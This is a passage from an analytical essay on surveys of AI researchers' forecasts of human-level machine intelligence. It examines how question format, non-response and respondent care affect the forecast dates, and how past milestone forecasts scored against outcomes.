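Nobody has established why the formats produce different dates. Several possible explanations predict different patterns, so researchers can roughly check them against the raw answers.

The years in the question may act as anchors. A respondent who has never considered when shops could do without sales staff might see 10, 20 and 50 years, take them as a hint about the plausible range, and give a low probability for 10 years, a middling one for 20 and a high one for 50. Her 50% date would then be near 20 years, almost regardless of what she would have said unprompted. Economists have found in experiments that preset ranges can shift people's answers in this way. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking American households for inflation forecasts, one with preset ranges and one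 built around scenarios, and the same people's answers differed between the two.

Anchoring fits the retail example well. Most people who named a year for the 50% chance chose one at most 20 years away, so a pull towards 20 would make the date later. Anchoring doesn't fit full automation of labor as well. People who named years put the 50% date 70 years away, so a pull towards 10, 20 and 50 should make it earlier. If anything, the answers from people asked for probabilities imply a later date. They gave a median probability of only 10% for a 50-year period, while the median date for a 10% chance among people who named years was 40 years away.

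People may also misuse the ends of the probability scale. Only the fixed-years framing lets respondents answer 0% or 100%, and many do. At least half of those asked about full automation within 10 years said 0%, while more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople by 2073 said 100%. (People in the fixed-probabilities framing can write "never", which the 2023 analysis converts to 100 million years, but they can't say they are certain that the milestone will have arrived by a given year.) If some of the zeros are small probabilities rounded down, they make remote milestones look even more remote. But rounding up to 100% makes near milestones look nearer, and the retail date still came out later in the fixed-years framing.

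People might instead avoid the ends of the scale because certainty feels rash. Suppose everyone shades their probabilities towards 50%, so that a belief of 10% becomes an answer of 20% and a belief of 90% becomes 80%. This would flatten the curve without moving the date at which it reaches 50%. It would also make the probabilities for early years too high. In the HLMI answers, they look too low. The median date for a 10% chance was 5 years away, but people asked about 10 years gave a median probability of 10%.

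A more promising explanation is that people start from one value and adjust too little. A researcher asked to name a year may imagine a route to HLMI, estimate when it would be complete, and adjust from that date to get her 10% and 90% dates. The imagined route leaves out most of what could go wrong, so the starting date is too early, and small adjustments don't correct it. If asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, she may start from the present, in which HLMI doesn't exist, and add probability as she thinks of ways to get there. If she stops too soon, her probability is too low. Together these habits would produce later dates in the fixed-years framing for both near and remote milestones, which is the pattern in the data.

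There is little direct evidence for this. The median number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation was 50, 100 and 200 in 2016, and 40, 70 and 100 in 2023. It looks as though people halved and doubled the middle number in 2016, and subtracted and added 30 years in 2023. But these are medians over many people who like round numbers, so they are weak evidence of how any one person arrived at an answer.

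Some of the gap may come from misreading. The fixed-years question asks for cumulative probabilities, so the chance within 40 years includes the chance within 20, but some respondents evidently treated the periods as separate. In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people, about 3% of all answers to timing questions, because the probabilities were lower for longer periods. They also discarded 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100, if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

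The misreadings that get through this filter would push dates later. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, a 30% chance in the next 10 and a 50% chance in the 20 after that. Her 50% date is 20 years away. But if she enters 20, 30 and 50, the analysts read her answer as a 50% chance within 40 years, twice as long as she meant. Because the numbers rise, her answer stays in the data unless she gives falling probabilities on another question.

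This can't be the main explanation for retail salespeople, because the median answers for 2043 and 2073 already add up to 140%. It could matter for HLMI. One could use the public data to check how many of the remaining fixed-years answers add up to exactly 100, and how far the HLMI date moves without them.

### Which format is more accurate?

Decision analysts had compared the two formats well before the first ESPAI wave. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that shows a given chance. Participants looked either for the value of an uncertain quantity that matched a fixed sector or for the probability that matched a fixed value. The fixed-value method, which corresponds to ESPAI's fixed-years framing, was slightly but consistently better. Its answers were more often in a possible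 order, more accurate and more precise. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

Taken at face value, that result favours the 34-year wait over the 17-year one, but only weakly. The advantage was slight, and participants reached their answers by comparing chances with a wheel, whereas ESPAI respondents type three numbers into boxes.

A much larger experiment gives a more mixed picture. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online and asked them to forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble on a set date. In one format, participants gave the values that matched probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the other, they divided 100% probability among five ranges of values. Each participant forecast some quantities twice, using one format in a survey at the start of the study and the other in a survey at the end.

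The fixed-probabilities format was much better at identifying skilled forecasters. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys with fixed probabilities, but only 17% with fixed ranges.

That result concerns reliability, meaning how consistently a format separates good forecasters from bad ones. A reliable format can still push everybody's answers in the same direction. The study scored the two formats with different rules, so the scores can't show directly which format came closer to the truth. Its simulations also suggest that part of the difference between the formats comes from the scoring. When a quantity ends up near its expected value, the score for fixed ranges hardly separates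 forecasters. When it ends up far away, poor forecasters who made extreme guesses can get a perfect score by luck.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, the study's preprint, also reports more errors and more signs of poor comprehension in the fixed-probabilities format. Some participants gave their values in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if sketching a bell curve. Abbas and colleagues had likewise found more answers in an impossible order when the probabilities were fixed.

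ESPAI's fixed-years framing may not be the easier one to understand, because it lacks a safeguard that Zhu and colleagues used. Their participants had to make five separate probabilities add up to 100 and could see a running total. ESPAI asks about overlapping periods and displays no total, so respondents could misread the question in the way described above.

These experiments also involve quantities unlike HLMI. Forecasters can consult an exchange rate's history, and its value on a given day is soon known. HLMI will arrive at most once, perhaps decades from now. Grace and colleagues wrote in the 2016 paper that the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, and AI Impacts also says it doesn't know which is more reliable. The later work hasn't settled the question for events like HLMI.

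ESPAI's own experiment can't settle this either, because randomisation shows that the format changes the answers but not which answers are right. The format that better captures what researchers believe may not be the one that comes closer to the year HLMI arrives. If HLMI arrives in 2035, the fixed-probabilities date of 2040 will be closer, even if the fixed-years date of 2057 better reflects what researchers believed. Scoring both formats on milestones whose forecast dates have passed would help show which is more accurate, but only for short-range forecasts.

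Until then, AI Impacts pools the formats, which the 2016 paper presents as a default without other guidance. Pooling works well if one format gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late, as the explanation based on starting points implies. If one format is about right, pooling moves the date seven or ten years away from it, depending on which one is right. The experiment is therefore a reason to treat the middle of the forecast as uncertain by about a decade in either direction, on top of every other source of error, but it gives no reason to expect HLMI earlier or later than 2047.

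A different way of asking might reduce the problem. In an experiment reported in *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014), participants watched 100 numbers flash on a screen and then predicted what another sample from the same source would look like. Some answered direct questions about the new sample's median, extremes and other points, while others drew the whole distribution with a simple on-screen tool. Drawing yielded more information and seemed to reduce the influence of irrelevant details of presentation.

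ESPAI respondents never see the curve that analysts fit to their three numbers. The survey could show respondents in both formats their curve and let them correct it. If the two groups' curves then converged, the gap would have come largely from answers that people don't endorse on reflection. If they met near 17 years, that would mean the fixed-years framing had been distorting opinions, while a meeting point near 34 would point to the fixed-probabilities framing.

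### Changes between waves

A format that distorts the date needn't distort a change in the date. Suppose the fixed-years framing multiplies everyone's wait by some factor *c*. If the undistorted waits in two waves are *T*₁ and *T*₂, the survey records *cT*₁ and *cT*₂, and the ratio between them is

*cT*₂ / *cT*₁ = *T*₂ / *T*₁

If the question format multiplies both forecasts by the same factor, the factor cancels, so the proportional change between them is correct even if both dates are wrong. If the format adds a fixed number of years to both, the difference in years is correct.

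The fall in the HLMI wait between 2022 and 2023 passes a strict version of this test. The fixed-years wait in 2023, the longer of the two, was 34 years, which is still below the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Because the 2022 figure included fixed-probabilities answers, which shorten the combined wait, the fixed-years wait must have fallen by more than three years. If the format had the same proportional effect in both surveys, the separate waits in 2022 would have been about 26 and 52 years, and each would have fallen by roughly a third by 2023.

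Grace and colleagues also tested the change within the fixed-probabilities framing alone, comparing averages after trimming extreme answers. The fall was significant for HLMI (*p* = 0.0001) and for full automation of labor (*p* = 0.0052). The format was the same in both years, so it can't have caused these differences.

This argument assumes that the distortion stays about the same size. The estimates of 29% in 2016 and 50% in 2023 are weak evidence that it grew, because they come from different calculations and the earlier one is very uncertain. A growing distortion could create a false trend within one format, but it is harder to see how it could shift answers in both formats in the same direction, as happened between 2022 and 2023, unless both became more biased towards early dates over those fourteen months.

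Zhang and colleagues controlled for even more by resurveying people who had answered in 2016. For 49 of them, they could compare two forecasts by the same person in the same format. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The date from newly contacted researchers was 2060, close to the 2058 that the same method gives for the 2016 survey. The change among the 49 wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people had become more pessimistic. But it does show that forecasts don't automatically move earlier when the format stays the same.

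Comparisons between groups within a wave are safe for a similar reason. Random assignment gives researchers from Asia and North America roughly the same mix of formats, so the format doesn't explain the difference between their dates. Comparisons between ESPAI and older surveys are riskier. Grace and colleagues noted in 2016 that recent surveys on HLMI had used the fixed-probabilities framing. Suppose such a survey had found a wait of 17 years, and ESPAI then asked the same people in both formats and reported a combined wait of 24. Researchers would seem to have become seven years more pessimistic even though nobody had changed their mind.

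## Who answered and how much care they took

The wording experiments compare people who all agreed to take part, so their results hold even if those people are unrepresentative of the field. The published dates depend more on who answered. If researchers who expect HLMI late mostly ignored the invitation, 2047 is too early as a summary of the field's opinion, however the question was worded. Critics also doubt that respondents gave the questions much thought.

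### From 20,066 addresses to 2,778 answers

Participation has fallen with each published wave. The response rate was about 21% in 2016. Grace and colleagues report 17% for 2022 and 15% for 2023. They also give the count at each stage in 2023:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Addresses that worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
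| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The 15% is a share of the working addresses. As a share of all the names collected, it is just under 13%.

About 15,700 people with working addresses gave no answers. Of these, 97% never opened the survey, so they never saw the questions. The other 492 opened it and left without answering.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues tried paying respondents to increase the response rate. They offered $50, or the same amount to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group had "substantially higher response rates", so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Payment may also change who answers by attracting people without strong opinions about AI. The team cites research in which incentives reduced bias in online employer reviews.

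The invitation didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and named some of the organisers and their affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about it. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9%, which reminders later raised to about 17%. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, but there was no sign in the results that a familiar name attracted a particular kind of respondent.

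To see which groups were underrepresented in the 2023 survey, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of each group. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia at 84%.

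Well-established researchers were also less likely to answer Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which had a 20% response rate. Compared with a sample of 446 non-respondents, respondents were more often PhD students (33% against 20%) and more often worked in academia (80% against 68%). They also had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many papers a researcher publishes and how often others cite them.

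These traits matter for the forecast only if respondents who differ in them give different dates, and mostly they don't. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates in the 2023 ESPAI. In the 2019 survey, neither citations nor working in academia predicted the date. However, the ESPAI comparison by citations included only about 230 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few years. The clear exception is region, where respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

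### How far the missing answers could move the date

With 85% of invited researchers silent, the survey by itself proves very little about the whole group. About half of the respondents put their own 50% date for HLMI before 2047. Let *r* be the response rate, *a* the share of respondents with such an early date and *b* the unknown share among everyone else. The share among all invited researchers is

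*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b* = 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × *b*

The total ranges from 7.5%, if no non-respondent would have given an early date (*b* = 0), to 92.5%, if all of them would have (*b* = 1). The survey can't narrow this range without some assumption about the people who didn't answer.

These limits are a harsh standard, and much better surveys fail it too. With a 60% response rate, the share could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%. To get a useful answer, one has to ask how different the non-respondents are likely to be. For an average, the error is

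(1 − *r*) × (average among respondents − average among non-respondents)

If non-respondents would have given dates ten years later than respondents on average, the average from a survey with a 15% response rate is 8.5 years too early, and with a 60% rate it is 4 years too early. A lower response rate increases the bias only if the two groups differ. This fits a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies, in which Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found that the response rate is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

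The measured traits suggest a small error. About 39% of the HLMI respondents with a known region had studied in Asia. If such researchers responded at 84% of the overall rate, they make up about 46% of the people invited. Weighting them at 46% would move the date earlier by (0.46 − 0.39) × 11 years, which is less than one year.

The shortage of industry researchers can't shift the overall forecast much either. Suppose they make up 20% of respondents and, given the measured ratio, about 31% of everyone invited. Even if they expected HLMI ten years later than the other respondents, correcting their share would make the forecast only about one year later.

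This leaves traits that can't be looked up on a web page, most importantly researchers' opinions about HLMI. A researcher might delete the email because they think talk of HLMI is silly or because they find it frightening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early.

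If people with early dates are *k* times as likely to respond as people with late ones, and the two groups are equally common among respondents, the true share with early dates is 1 / (1 + *k*). If *k* is 2, which is about as large as the largest measured difference, the one for industry, the true share is 33%, compared with 50% among respondents.

The raw answers allow a rough conversion into years. Among people who named years, the median 50% date was 20 years away, and 85% of the answers were 50 years or less. With *k* = 2, the median for all invited researchers would be between 25 and 30 years away. With *k* = 3, it would be a little over 30. If people with late dates were instead keener to answer, by a factor of 2, the median would fall to about 15 years.

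Non-response could therefore plausibly shift the HLMI date by five to ten years. That error is serious, but no bigger than the one from the choice of answer format, and far smaller than the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

### The dispute over the response rate

Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Within hours, a commenter called lilly objected to the response rate. Lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. Lilly didn't accept that expert surveys just get low response rates, since 26% is a lot higher than 15% and few large surveys pay so well. Lilly added that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

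Grace replied that the invitation hadn't told people the topic that specifically. She also asked why lilly's impression of what researchers think, which rested partly on conversations with two computer science professors, should be less biased than the survey. That is a fair challenge, because a handful of acquaintances is also a sample with an unknown response rate, but it doesn't show that the survey is unbiased.

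Lilly also proposed inviting a smaller random sample, perhaps 4,000 people, and paying each much more, say $100. Grace answered that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The idea is still sound in principle, because a smaller survey with a high response rate would give narrower limits than a huge one with a low rate, and comparing the two would show how much nonresponse affects the results. Grace later suggested something similar in an FAQ, which was to pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect.

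Another commenter thought it implausible that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, because the invitation was about "progress in AI" and measured differences were around 1.5 times. This commenter also pointed out that non-response biases comparisons between questions or between years less.

The October 2025 FAQ defends the 15% response rate as typical or better. It relies on a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but lower rates for longer invitation lists, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000. The analysis therefore supports lilly if ESPAI is compared with all surveys, and Grace if it is compared with large ones. Grace also compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

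That comparison doesn't help much with the question of bias, though it makes ESPAI look like the better survey. At a 4% response rate, the limits worked out above would run from 2% to 98% instead of from 7.5% to 92.5%. Both ranges are so wide that interpreting either survey requires an assumption about the people who didn't respond.

The FAQ's argument about what people could have known before answering is more persuasive. They could see only the first three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, but only 73% did in 2022, so the argument is weaker for that wave.

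Most of this dispute concerns the answers about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. It is less obvious whether such a bias would make the forecast dates earlier or later. People who worry about AI and people who are excited about it may both expect HLMI soon, and both have more reason to take part than sceptics who think it is centuries away.

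Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to find these sceptics after polling several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. One invited speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". As they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. All three expected HLMI earlier than the mean for their group. Two also expected it earlier than the median, and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but three replies out of 28 can't settle the matter.

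In 2024 Grace's team added a link that let people say why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, 12 used it. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One feared that it would help campaigns to slow AI down, and the other that it would draw attention away from present problems. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate how common such motives are.

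The survey's history is a further hint that falling participation did not make the dates earlier, because the two did not move together. The response rate fell by about four percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved by one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved by thirteen years although the rate fell by only two points.

### Sixteen minutes for the whole survey

Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent took 16 minutes, so the $50 works out to almost $190 an hour. In that time, respondents estimated when several milestones would be reached, gave probabilities for how HLMI would turn out, answered questions about risk and described their own background.

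The 2,752 people who gave forecasts in 2023 answered 17,793 questions about milestones, or about six and a half each, and every answer required three numbers. If a typical respondent had spent all 16 minutes on these questions, each milestone would have got about two and a half minutes, and the real figure must be lower. Respondents had enough time to write down opinions they already held, but hardly enough to form new ones about the automation of every human task.

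Only 7.6% of respondents said that, before the survey, they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These are the shares who chose the top answer, so the other respondents were not necessarily all new to the subject. On the question about social impacts, the top answer meant that the subject had been "a particular interest", and the one below it was for people who had thought enough to have their own views.

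Some answers were plainly wrong. The team discarded answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, or 7.5% of the 2,752 who gave forecasts. (Elsewhere, the same paper gives the number as 196.) This mistake is easiest to make in the fixed-years framing. If nearly all of these people got that framing, they were about 15% of the half of the sample that received it.

These respondents seem to have misunderstood what the question asked for, rather than merely rushed. They gave 555 impossible answers, an average of 2.7 each, out of the six or seven milestones that a typical respondent dated. They made the same mistake repeatedly, whereas a slip would usually affect only one answer.

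Mistakes of this kind were about as common in earlier surveys. In the 2022 wave, 38 of 711 people (5%) made one. Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 (4%) of the roughly 310 people who answered their forecasting questions.

In other ways people seem to have taken the survey seriously. They could skip all but one of the questions and still be paid, yet on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the question people skipped most often, which asked how many years it would take until the job of AI researcher was automatable, was answered by 90%. But filling in a box takes little effort, so these rates are better evidence that people cooperated than that they thought carefully about their answers.

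### Whether more thought changes the dates

A forecast made in two minutes isn't necessarily worse than one made in an hour. One could check by comparing the HLMI dates of people who had thought a lot about the timing with those of people who hadn't. Grace and colleagues break down the answers about risk this way, but not the dates. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, but people who were already worried may also have been more likely to think about it.

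The nearest evidence on dates comes from the 2019 survey, in which 289 people with usable HLMI forecasts reported how familiar they were with AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI. Most people who know that field will have come across arguments about timing. Each step up the familiarity scale was associated with a roughly 15% longer expected wait for HLMI, but the uncertainty runs from 6% shorter to over 40% longer, so there may be no effect. There is no sign that better-informed researchers expect HLMI much sooner. But familiarity with AI safety isn't the same as having worked on a forecast, and the survey doesn't show whether a few hours of work would have changed anyone's date.

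Asking the same people twice is another way to find out whether there is a settled opinion behind the answers. The 49 people who gave Zhang and colleagues a second forecast in 2019 allow a rough test, since they saw the original definition of HLMI both times. They are a small part of the 2016 group: the team wrote to all 352 respondents and got 84 replies. Their combined date moved 14 years later, perhaps by chance, but the raw medians show that the two formats behaved differently:

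| Question | People | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 27 | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 22 | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

Among the 27 people who named years, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2063 to 2059, and a test on all their answers found no significant shift (*p* = 0.86). Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though the 40 years ended three years later when they were asked again. This shift was significant (*p* = 0.03). The groups are too small to conclude with confidence that one format gives more stable answers than the other.

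The stable medians are also weaker evidence of settled views than they seem. If everybody had made up a number on the spot in 2016 and a new one in 2019, the medians would still match as long as the same habits produced both sets of numbers. The correlation between each person's two answers would be a better test.

Individual answers were very unstable, at least at the extremes. Among the 27 people who named years, the average wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125, so at least one person must have cut a forecast by more than 300 years. The average wait for a 90% chance fell from over 11,000 years to 625. Someone who writes 10,000 years probably means "not in any future I can picture" and may choose a very different number next time.

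The two surveys were also three years apart, and in that time people had seen new results that an honest forecaster should react to. A second survey a few weeks after the first would make it much easier to tell unstable answers from changes due to learning.

### Less self-selected, less prepared

Grace and colleagues use the 7.6% figure to show that enthusiasts didn't take over the survey, and a critic can use it to show that most respondents had no well-developed forecast to report. Both are right, but it is hard to argue strongly both that the sample was self-selected and that its members had given the subject little thought. The more the respondents resemble busy researchers who rarely think about HLMI, the less reason there is to suspect self-selection or to expect carefully prepared answers.

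Grace's best argument about risk can also be used against the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. The headline figure therefore doesn't depend on people with a special interest, but it also matches the answer of people who said they had discussed the subject a few times at most. In the forum exchange, the commenter who defended the survey against the charge of self-selection thought this lack of prior thought was a much larger problem for interpreting the results.

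Whether the low response rate matters more than how little thought respondents gave their answers depends on what the survey is for. The missing 85% are a concern for anyone who wants to know what AI researchers believe, but less so for someone who wants to know when HLMI will arrive, unless the nonrespondents would have forecast better. Answers from all 18,459 would measure the field's opinion more accurately, but if the others had thought about HLMI as little as most respondents had, that opinion would still have been formed in a few minutes.

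The remedies also conflict. Higher pay and a shorter survey might bring in more uninterested researchers. Longer questions, or a request to explain each answer, would make those who stay think more carefully but would probably drive others away. LEAP, an expert panel, gets more time from each member, a median of 44 minutes, but only from people willing to give it.

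## How earlier forecasts turned out

Inconsistent answers matter mainly because they may be a sign of inaccuracy, and the accuracy of some ESPAI forecasts can now be checked directly. Besides asking about HLMI and FAOL, AI Impacts asked researchers when each of a list of narrow tasks would become feasible, with 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022 and 39 in 2023. A task counts as feasible once a top lab could manage it within a year. Grace and colleagues found that the combined 2016 forecasts put 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

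### Eight milestones

The table's dates for the 2016 and 2023 surveys are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%. For two of the 2023 tasks, Grace and colleagues plot the date but don't state it, though it falls within ten years. The dates for the 2022 survey are the median answers that the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared with the outcomes.

| Milestone | What counts | Even-odds year (wave) | What happened |
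|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | "Concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for algorithms like quicksort, from a specification and examples | 2024 (2016), 2025 (2022) | Reached in 2021 |
| Poker | "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2020 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Reached in 2019 |
| Angry Birds | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2019 (2016), 2024 (2022) | Not reached by 2023 |
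| Laundry | "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 (2016), 2027 (2022) | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Putnam competition | "Perform as well as the best human entrants" in this mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 (2016), 2027 (2022), by 2033 (2023) | Reached by October 2026 at the latest |
| Security flaw | From a one-sentence instruction and with no other help, repair a security hole in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use, after first finding it | By 2033 (2023) | Almost certainly reached by August 2025 |
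| Replication | Given a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, "replicate the study without more input from humans" | 2035 (2023) | Unclear |
| Unsolved mathematics problem | Given a list of long-standing open problems, "solve one without more input from humans" | 2050 (2023) | Reached in October 2026 |

Later progress can't rescue the 2016 dates for laundry and Angry Birds, which passed before any machine could do either.

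The evidence on the Putnam competition is indirect. One of OpenAI's models solved open research problems in October 2026, so it can match the best undergraduates, and earlier models probably could too.

Judging the security milestone also takes some inference. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, but the systems also found some real ones. Teams had built the systems for the contest, so the systems didn't start from a one-sentence instruction. But the milestone requires only that a top lab could do it within a year, and there is little doubt that one could.

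The mathematics problem needs the most care because the best-known recent result doesn't clearly fit the survey question's wording. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the question gives as examples. But Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so there was plenty of human input.

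OpenAI's results from October 2026 fit much better. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Giving a model a list of problems and letting it work without help is almost exactly what the survey describes.

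One could object that progress on a problem isn't a solution, and that most of the 372 problems are less famous than the survey's examples. A stricter standard, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem with no human help, may take longer to meet, but the forecast was for 2050.

The replication milestone is the hardest to settle. AI may well be able to replicate a paper by now, since the paper already describes what to do and what to expect, and so replication takes less judgement than original research. But the survey's definition also requires the replication to meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results, so the milestone can't count as reached without a test against those standards.

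### Why a list of successes misleads

Researchers look far too cautious in the mathematics rows, but milestones that AI has already reached are a skewed sample. By 2026, we can find out that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. A list of reached milestones will therefore contain mostly forecasts that were too late, even if the forecasters as a group had no bias.

Before a forecast's date arrives, events can show that the date was too late, but not that it was too early. The 2016 respondents expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets in 2028, so an earlier robot victory would show that their date was too late. The same applies until 2040 to the forecast for wiring a new house, which was 17 years away in 2023, according to VentureBeat.

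The trap affects the most quoted criticism of the survey's record. Alexander graded the 2022 wave in 2023 and found that nine milestones had arrived sooner than the median forecast and none later. The earliest median date in that wave was 2024, for Angry Birds. No forecast could have been too early by 2023, so the score of nine to nil was partly a matter of when he looked. (It could even have been eleven to nil. Alexander's table for 2016 counts transcribing speech and making video from a new angle as reached, and the table for 2022 doesn't.)

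Two of Alexander's other findings are harder to explain away. The respondents gave eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did, and some had already arrived before the survey went out. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after it could. These are mistakes about what AI could already do, so selection can't have produced them. But some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as harder than it was.

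Five more of the nine tasks became achievable with ChatGPT, which was released a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. All five involve explaining, answering questions or writing a program, so underestimating language models was enough to get them all wrong, and they shouldn't be counted as independent failures.

### Scoring every forecast

A fair test includes the forecasts whose dates passed without the event, and it uses the stated probabilities instead of just the 50% date. The usual measure is the Brier score. If *p* is the probability someone gave and *o* is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the score is

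(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, using what AI could do after 6.5 years to allow for the extra year in the definition of "feasible". For the Python milestone, the median answers from respondents who named years were 3 years until a 10% chance and 10 years until a 50% chance. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated probability, which gives 10%. AI could write the code, so the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very poor. A straight line between the two stated points would give a probability of 24% and a score of 0.57. For laundry, respondents gave a 50% chance at 5.5 years and the milestone wasn't met, so the score is 0.25.

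Levermore gave the researchers an average score of 0.21 across all 32 milestones. He judged that ten milestones had happened, and the answers implied about nine. Making every forecast 1.5 times later would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both), and making every forecast 1.5 times sooner would have worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job. Using straight lines between the stated points instead of rounding down gives an average of about 0.22, so the rounding makes little difference overall.

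The researchers' score of 0.21 only matches what someone would have scored by giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the researchers did well to get the overall pace right. They were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. With Levermore's rounding, they gave an average chance of 30% to the milestones that happened and 17% to those that didn't.

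Levermore tested whether the researchers had some idea of the order in which the milestones would be reached. He shuffled their forecasts among the milestones once, which gave a score of 0.31. The average over every possible shuffle would be about 0.27, so the researchers did have some idea of the order, but less than his single shuffle suggests.

About 70% of the total penalty comes from six milestones that happened despite a rounded forecast of 10%: writing Python, transcribing speech, creating video from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. Progress was slower than forecast on StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly and folding laundry. Levermore describes the pattern as faster progress than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

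Alexander graded the same wave and also found no overall bias, counting six forecasts as too early and six as too late. (A strict count of every date in his table, including a miss of half a year, gives eight too early.) Only one milestone, Angry Birds, had not been reached by the date by which respondents gave it a 90% chance.

The 2022 forecasts may have done so much worse because, as Alexander suspects, people partly choose a number of years that sounds right, such as six for something hard but not hopeless, and give the same number whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if people had simply repeated the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group might have looked accurate because the numbers its members habitually gave happened to match the pace of progress.

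The Putnam forecast is an exception, because it moved from around 2050 to 2027 in those six years. The researchers could revise a date drastically, and this revision was right. But Alexander also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the 2022 group's expected order of the milestones and the actual order.

### Which answer format came closer

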